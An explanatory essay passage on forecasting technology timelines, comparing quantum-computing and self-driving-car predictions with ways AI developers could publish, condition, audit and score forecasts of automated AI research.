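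IBM has kept Starling's date of 2029 in both versions but has changed Blue Jay's from "in 2033" to the less exact "by 2033+". The plus sign means IBM can hardly miss the date, and Google can hardly miss its "2025+" for the same reason. *Our quantum hardware* still describes the long-lived logical qubit as Google's next milestone.

### Preparing for a computer without an arrival date

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects data online. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and wait for a machine that can read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Data are at risk if

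*X + Y > Z*

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years an organization needs to change its encryption, and Z is the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. The organization will still be sending some data with the old encryption in year Y, and those data have to stay secret until year X + Y.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 30 years and needs five years to change its encryption, while a quantum computer is 15 years away. *Store now, decrypt later* uses these sample values. The first two add up to 35 years, which is more than 15, so the hospital is at risk. A record it sends in year 5 should stay secret until year 35, but someone who copied it could read it from year 15, 20 years too early.

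The hospital would be at risk whether the computer were 10 or 30 years away, so it should start now and doesn't need a good forecast to decide. Even an immediate change couldn't protect records that someone had already copied.

A forecast matters more to a company that must keep its data secret for three years and needs seven years to change its encryption. It can wait up to five years to start if a computer that can break its current encryption is 15 years away, but it is already two years late if that computer is eight years away.

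Quantum computers could also forge digital signatures, which show that a software update comes from its maker. An attacker can't forge a signature this way until the computer exists, so X is roughly zero and the organization mainly has to compare Y with Z. But Y can be long, because some satellites and vehicles stay in service for 20 years and are hard to update.

Governments have set deadlines for replacing encryption without predicting when a quantum computer could break it. In 2022 the White House set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035. Officials had good reason to start early, since the previous major change in encryption took almost two decades.

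These deadlines can still turn out to be too late. Google and the internet company Cloudflare have chosen 2029 for their changeovers. Arqit's *Two clocks* advises other companies to plan for the same year, although Arqit sells quantum-safe encryption and benefits from urgency. In *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines*, from April 2026, an engineer writes that he dropped from a draft article the assumption that there was time to adapt systems to the new signatures, because he now thought the work might have to be finished by 2029 instead of 2035.

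The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards that take years to build. But cryptographers already know which methods a quantum computer would break and have replacements for them, while nobody has an equally well-tested safeguard against the dangers of automated AI research. That makes it hard to estimate how many years a developer would need to put one in place.

### Self-driving cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. Level 4 needs no driver within certain areas or conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

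The levels have no dates, but companies were happy to supply their own. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*, Automotive World's *Autonomous vehicle reality check* and Invezz's *Is full self-driving real or just hype?* describe these examples, none of which came true on time:

| Company | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | A car drives itself across the United States | End of 2017 |
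| Baidu | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 |
| Nissan | Full autonomy on the road | 2020 |
| Ford | Thousands of fully autonomous vehicles in operation | 2021 |
| Lyft | Most of its trips in fully autonomous cars | 2021 |

These articles focus on failures, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the industry's dates were wrong. But the misses came from companies with different technology and business plans, which suggests that the problem wasn't just one overconfident executive. Elon Musk, who also missed his dates for AI smarter than people, kept moving Tesla's dates for full autonomy. According to Communications of the ACM's *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, he predicted fully autonomous Teslas in 2017, 2019 and 2020, and again for the end of 2021.

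Many companies underestimated how hard it is to go from a car that usually drives well to one that almost never makes a serious mistake. *Driverless Cars Stall* explains that hazards on city streets vary widely, and that the most dangerous situations are so rare that engineers struggle to build models that can handle them. A good demonstration on a familiar route is weak evidence that a car can handle these situations.

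By 2021, venture capitalists had put an estimated $100 billion into self-driving technology, according to The Conversation's *We were told we'd be riding in self-driving cars by now*. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022. General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in late 2024 after spending $10 billion.

In Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, recalls that everyone talking about autonomous cars four years earlier had said "they’d be here by now". His remark is evidence that people in the industry were disappointed by the broken promises too, but it doesn't measure how much the public's trust fell.

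Regulators worried more about what people did with the cars than about missed dates. Francis (2020) reports in *Will autonomous vehicles always be a pipedream?* that in February 2020 a US safety board told Tesla to stop enabling drivers of partly automated cars to "pretend that they have driverless cars". Repeated promises of full autonomy may have encouraged that confusion, as may the cars' design and marketing. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, an accident that a more accurate launch date wouldn't have prevented.

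Driverless cars eventually arrived, in a more limited form than many companies had promised. By September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, offered driverless rides to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo's cars are Level 4 rather than Level 5 because they work only in certain areas.

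Driverless cars gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half the miles they drove were without a passenger. The predicted dates for driverless cars had passed by 2021, but someone who dismissed the technology for that reason would have been wrong. A city that cut its bus service in 2016 because of those dates would also have made a mistake, since it would have left people stranded.

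Self-driving services are hard to forecast because a company needs a permit and a very safe car before it can offer one. An AI developer can reach a capability in its own laboratory without a permit or a very safe product. Dates for AI capabilities could therefore prove more accurate than the carmakers' dates, but dates for the use of AI in hospitals or power stations may have similar problems.

### Suppliers, trends and tests in AI

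The chip industry's dates were most useful when many companies had to be ready at the same time, the trend had been steady for decades, and engineers could measure whether a factory had reached the next step. AI development only partly meets these conditions.

AI developers do share suppliers, including chipmakers, data centre builders and power companies. But a chipmaker mainly needs to know how many chips Anthropic will buy in 2028, not whether Claude will be able to run a research project by then. It can learn this from purchase contracts, without a public date for a capability. AI also has only a few leading developers, and their plans are private, so in this respect it looks more like chipmaking in 2016 than in 1992.

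The trends in AI are strong but cover only a few years. In the early 1990s, chip planners had nearly three decades of steady productivity gains to look back on, and they still made large mistakes about clock frequency and wafers. METR's record of AI time horizons goes back only to 2019, and the pace has already changed.

AI developers differ most from the chip industry in how they define milestones. A chipmaker can test whether a factory reliably prints 0.25-micrometre features, but there is no comparable test for OpenAI's "innovators" level. Benchmark scores and time horizons are better defined, though METR has struggled to make tests hard enough for the strongest models.

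The test also has to include the required reliability, which OpenAI left out when it defined its research intern. An AI agent that succeeds half the time may already be useful to a researcher, who can throw away the failed experiments, but nobody would ride in a taxi that arrives safely half the time.

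## What could developers publish instead of a single date?

Instead of a single date, a developer could publish a range of dates with probabilities, a forecast that depends on stated conditions, or regular figures on its current pace of progress. It could also give notice shortly before it expects to reach a capability level, or share its forecasts only with a regulator or outside evaluator.

| What the developer provides | What a planner learns | What rivals learn | How the developer could game it |
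|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what outsiders can infer | Very little | Change its private forecast unseen |
| One date | A year, without the odds | What the developer is aiming for | Loosen the definition as the date nears |
| Dates with probabilities | How likely a given deadline is to be too late | How confident the developer is | Give a range too wide to be wrong |
| A conditional forecast | How policy or spending would change the odds | Possibly which research looks promising | Choose a condition it can dispute later |
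| Figures on present pace | A trend to extend | Roughly how far ahead or behind they are | Pick flattering measures or leave out models |
| Advance notice | That it is time to start preparing | That a breakthrough may be near | Give notice constantly, or put off the test |
| A confidential forecast | Whatever the regulator or evaluator may pass on | Little, unless it leaks | Keep the public summary vague |

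### Dates with probabilities

Suppose a developer's forecast for automated AI research looks like this:

| When it arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 17% | 39% |
| 2029 | 12% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027, but there is a 78 percent chance that the system won't arrive that year. The median, the date by which the system has a 50 percent chance of having arrived, falls in late 2029. In forecasts of new technology, the median often falls later than the mode, because a system can't arrive earlier than today but could easily take decades.

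The developer could summarize the forecast by giving the dates by which it sees a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that the system will have arrived. These would be around June 2027, late 2029 and some time after 2035. If the developer thought there was a 20 percent chance that the system would never arrive, there would be no 90 percent date, and the developer should say so.

Different planners would use different dates. A security team that must not be late would prepare for the 10 percent date. A college that would waste money by retraining people too early might pay more attention to the median.

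The best-known confusion between a mode and a median concerns the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. On 22 November they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A reader who took the title as their central estimate would have spent more than seven months planning for too early a date.

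They were so specific because a scenario has to happen in some year, and because they hoped concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. But planners also need to know how likely other dates are. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the blogger Zvi worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario rather than a possibility.

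Rivals would learn somewhat more from three dates than from one, especially if the earliest suddenly moved up by two years. A developer could hide small changes by updating its forecast only twice a year and rounding each date to the nearest half-year, but hiding a large change would also mislead planners.

### Forecasts with conditions

A milestone's date depends on how much developers spend, whether they agree to slow down and which research ideas work. A developer can give a separate forecast for each case. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance of automated research by the end of 2028 if the industry doesn't slow down, and a 20 percent chance if it does. An official who thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown can combine the two:

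*0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%*

Another official, who puts the chance of a slowdown at 75 percent, would calculate a 30 percent chance of arrival. Both officials can use the developer's knowledge of the technology without accepting its view of politics. A legislator could also see that the developer expects a slowdown to cut the chance of arrival by 40 percentage points.

A condition about a technical result could reveal a lot to rivals. If a developer said that its median forecast would move from 2031 to 2028 if a particular new training method worked, rivals would know to try that method. A condition about total spending would reveal fairly little, since investors already demand much of that information.

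The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, is unusually detailed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave the date that each of several methods produced:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
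| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The earliest date is also one of the least reliable. The group's model had given a speed-up that large a very low probability, so the February date comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. If that probability was too low because part of the model is wrong, those simulations may be wrong about 2027 too. When the group also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

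Readers can at least see what evidence each date is based on and how far apart the dates are, which they couldn't have learned from a headline that gave only 2027.

If a forecast assumes no "substantial" slowdown, people may disagree about what counts as one. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks in 2026, and a forecaster who missed by a year might argue that this delay was substantial. A developer could prevent such disputes by defining a slowdown in advance, for example as an agreement by at least three leading companies to limit their training runs.

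A conditional warning may also become untestable if people heed it. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development. If companies did, the condition would not be met and nobody could grade the forecast for 2027.

### Figures on the present pace

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish measurements of how they use AI in research. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It hoped its own figures would encourage others to disclose theirs.

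A developer that publishes a trend but no date leaves outsiders to work out the date themselves, as Lifland and colleagues did with Anthropic's automation levels. Planners then get an estimate that the company hasn't endorsed, based on a record that is still short. The simple extrapolation also leaves out any further acceleration as AI does more of the work.

OpenAI warned that the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code researchers write, are hard to interpret. As AI takes over some tasks, the tasks it can't do take up more of the researchers' time and limit overall progress. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does half of the work ten times as fast. The project now takes 55 hours, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast, but a company that measured only the automated half would report a tenfold gain.

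Some indicators of progress would be more useful than others. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its research agents wrote between January and August. A large rise in that share would probably be better evidence than another rise in code that an automated researcher was near.

In October, a group of researchers proposed making such reports compulsory. It included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. As InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes the proposal, developers would have auditors inside the company and would have to report:

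- the share of research that AI systems carry out
- the rate of progress
- how the company divides its research spending
- how it uses AI in high-stakes research decisions

The group accepted that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could prevent an "intelligence explosion". The reports would still be useful if that happened, because officials could see progress levelling off and avoid spending money on an emergency that wasn't coming.

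Anthropic's objection to METR's report, that rivals could copy whatever was driving its progress, applies much more to the spending figures than to the overall rate. If a company moved half of its experiments to one kind of training, a competitor would want to know why. An auditor could see that breakdown while the public saw only the rate.

Developers also have to decide whether to count unreleased models, since including them raised METR's estimate for Anthropic. A reporting rule would need to specify this in advance. It would also need to require regular updates to the tests, or the published figure could level off while the models kept improving.

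Wording matters too. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public only that the speed-up was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic privately thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the rules had required a central estimate and a range, Anthropic would have had less room to choose the impression readers got.

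### Notice that a level is near

Instead of making long-range forecasts, a developer could make an announcement once it expects to reach a capability level within a set period. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that before training a model, companies state which capability level and risk thresholds they expect it to reach. They would also share other information that outsiders could use to check the prediction, and say in advance which teams would test the model.

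A company should be better at predicting its next model than at predicting 2030, and outsiders would soon know whether it was right. The paper argues that such predictions could help governments anticipate a model's effects, and that information shared before training could also help national cyber agencies protect the work from spies and saboteurs. But if training and testing take nine months, this notice comes too late for a safeguard that takes 18 months.

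For safeguards that take longer to prepare, a developer could promise to give notice once it estimates a 25 percent chance of reaching a level within two years. Even if its estimates were perfectly calibrated, about three out of four such notices would be false alarms. Waiting until the chance reached 75 percent would cut the false alarms to about one in four, but planners would more often have too little time. Each notice would also need a probability and an expiry date, because otherwise a developer could give notice all the time to avoid being accused of silence.

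The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a more limited disclosure. A company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, but would not have to explain how it developed that capability. It could also report through the government's AI Safety Institute, which would keep the company's name secret. A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher wrote the proposal together after disagreeing about an earlier California AI bill.

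This would reveal less to rivals than a forecast based on a technical result, though they might still guess which company was involved. The public would learn about the capability after it existed but possibly well before release, which is enough time to change a software filter but not to train a workforce.

A company that must report what it "first observes" has a reason not to look. METR acknowledged this danger in its proposal for more disclosure about internal models, along with the risk of leaking competitive information, according to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur. A fixed testing schedule would make it harder to put off an awkward discovery.

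If a company gives notice only when it releases a model publicly, it leaves out the models it uses privately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that developers increasingly use highly capable internal models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. It identifies information they should disclose about those models' capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. With these disclosures, a planner could learn that a company's internal models had reached a capability level, even if customers had to wait another year for it.

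### Forecasts that only an evaluator sees

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* also calls for companies to share information, including forecasts, benchmark results and survey data, so that outside experts can evaluate their safety claims. Companies could share information without publishing it. The options in METR's proposal, as PulseAugur summarizes it, include giving information to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

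The EU's code already calls for confidential timeline estimates from companies, and the EU's AI Office has discussed combining their forecasts. METR's investigation of Anthropic was a trial of the same idea with a private evaluator, though according to KSL, the redactions limited METR's ability to share more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

A company and its evaluator could agree on the form of the public summary before the evaluator saw any data. For example, the evaluator might publish whether the chance of a milestone within two years was below 10 percent, 10 to 25 percent, 25 to 50 percent, or higher. Planners could choose the cut-offs to suit their decisions. An agency that should start building a safeguard at 25 percent would learn whether the chance had reached that level, while rivals would see only a broad band.

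A developer could also seal its forecast and release it later. It would write its probabilities in a document and publish a hash, a short code computed from that document. After the due date it would release the document, and anyone could recompute the hash to check that the text hadn't changed. The document would need to include some random text, because otherwise a rival could try every likely forecast until the hash matched.

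A sealed forecast doesn't help anyone plan before it is opened, but it creates a record. The developer could cheat by sealing ten forecasts and opening only the most accurate one, so an evaluator would need to register every forecast and insist on seeing them all.

### Grading a forecast

The usual way to grade a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

*score = (p − outcome)²*

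Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, written as a fraction, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster can't get a good score by never committing.

Under the formula, a developer also gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is 70 percent and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 90 percent instead, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

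On a single event, however, an exaggerated forecast often scores better than an honest one. If the true chance is 70 percent and the event happens, the forecaster who said 90 percent scores 0.01, which is better than the 0.09 for the one who said 70 percent. Even after ten independent events of this kind, the honest forecaster is ahead only about 62 percent of the time, tied about 23 percent and behind about 15 percent. Telling the two apart would take longer with AI milestones, because they largely depend on the same technology and tend to come early or late together.

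A grader can score a range by treating each date as a separate question. The forecast in the table above gave a 22 percent chance by the end of 2027, 51 percent by the end of 2029 and 80 percent by the end of 2035. If the system arrived in 2028, the three scores would be about 0.05, 0.24 and 0.04, for an average of 0.11. If it hadn't arrived by the end of 2035, the average would be about 0.32. The three scores come from one event, so they are much weaker evidence than scores from three unrelated forecasts.

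The score means little unless everyone knows beforehand what counts as success and who decides. OpenAI graded its own research intern against a definition without a required success rate. If it had given the target a 70 percent chance, the forecast would have scored 0.09 under a lenient judge and 0.49 under a strict one, for the same system. A usable forecast would name the tasks, the success rate, how much human help is allowed, the due date and an independent judge. It should also specify what happens if the test leaks or becomes obsolete.

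Even with a good test and an honest judge, a developer has an advantage over a weather forecaster because it can change the outcome. Suppose it gave itself a 10 percent chance of reaching a milestone by the end of June, and its system is ready in the last week of June. Delaying the official test until July would improve its score from 0.81 to 0.01. An evaluator could help prevent this by controlling the testing dates. A developer could also forecast only things it was already sure to achieve. The evaluator could prevent that by choosing the questions and comparing the developer's score with those of outsiders who answered the same questions.

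The more dangerous temptation is to hurry. A developer that had announced a 90 percent chance would score 0.01 (lower is better) if it finished on time and 0.81 if it stopped for a safety problem and missed the date. The evaluator could cancel the forecast whenever a developer paused for safety, but then a company that was late for other reasons would have a reason to call its delay a safety pause. An evaluator inside the company could check when the problem appeared and whether work stopped, though in a close case it might still have to take the company's word for why it stopped.
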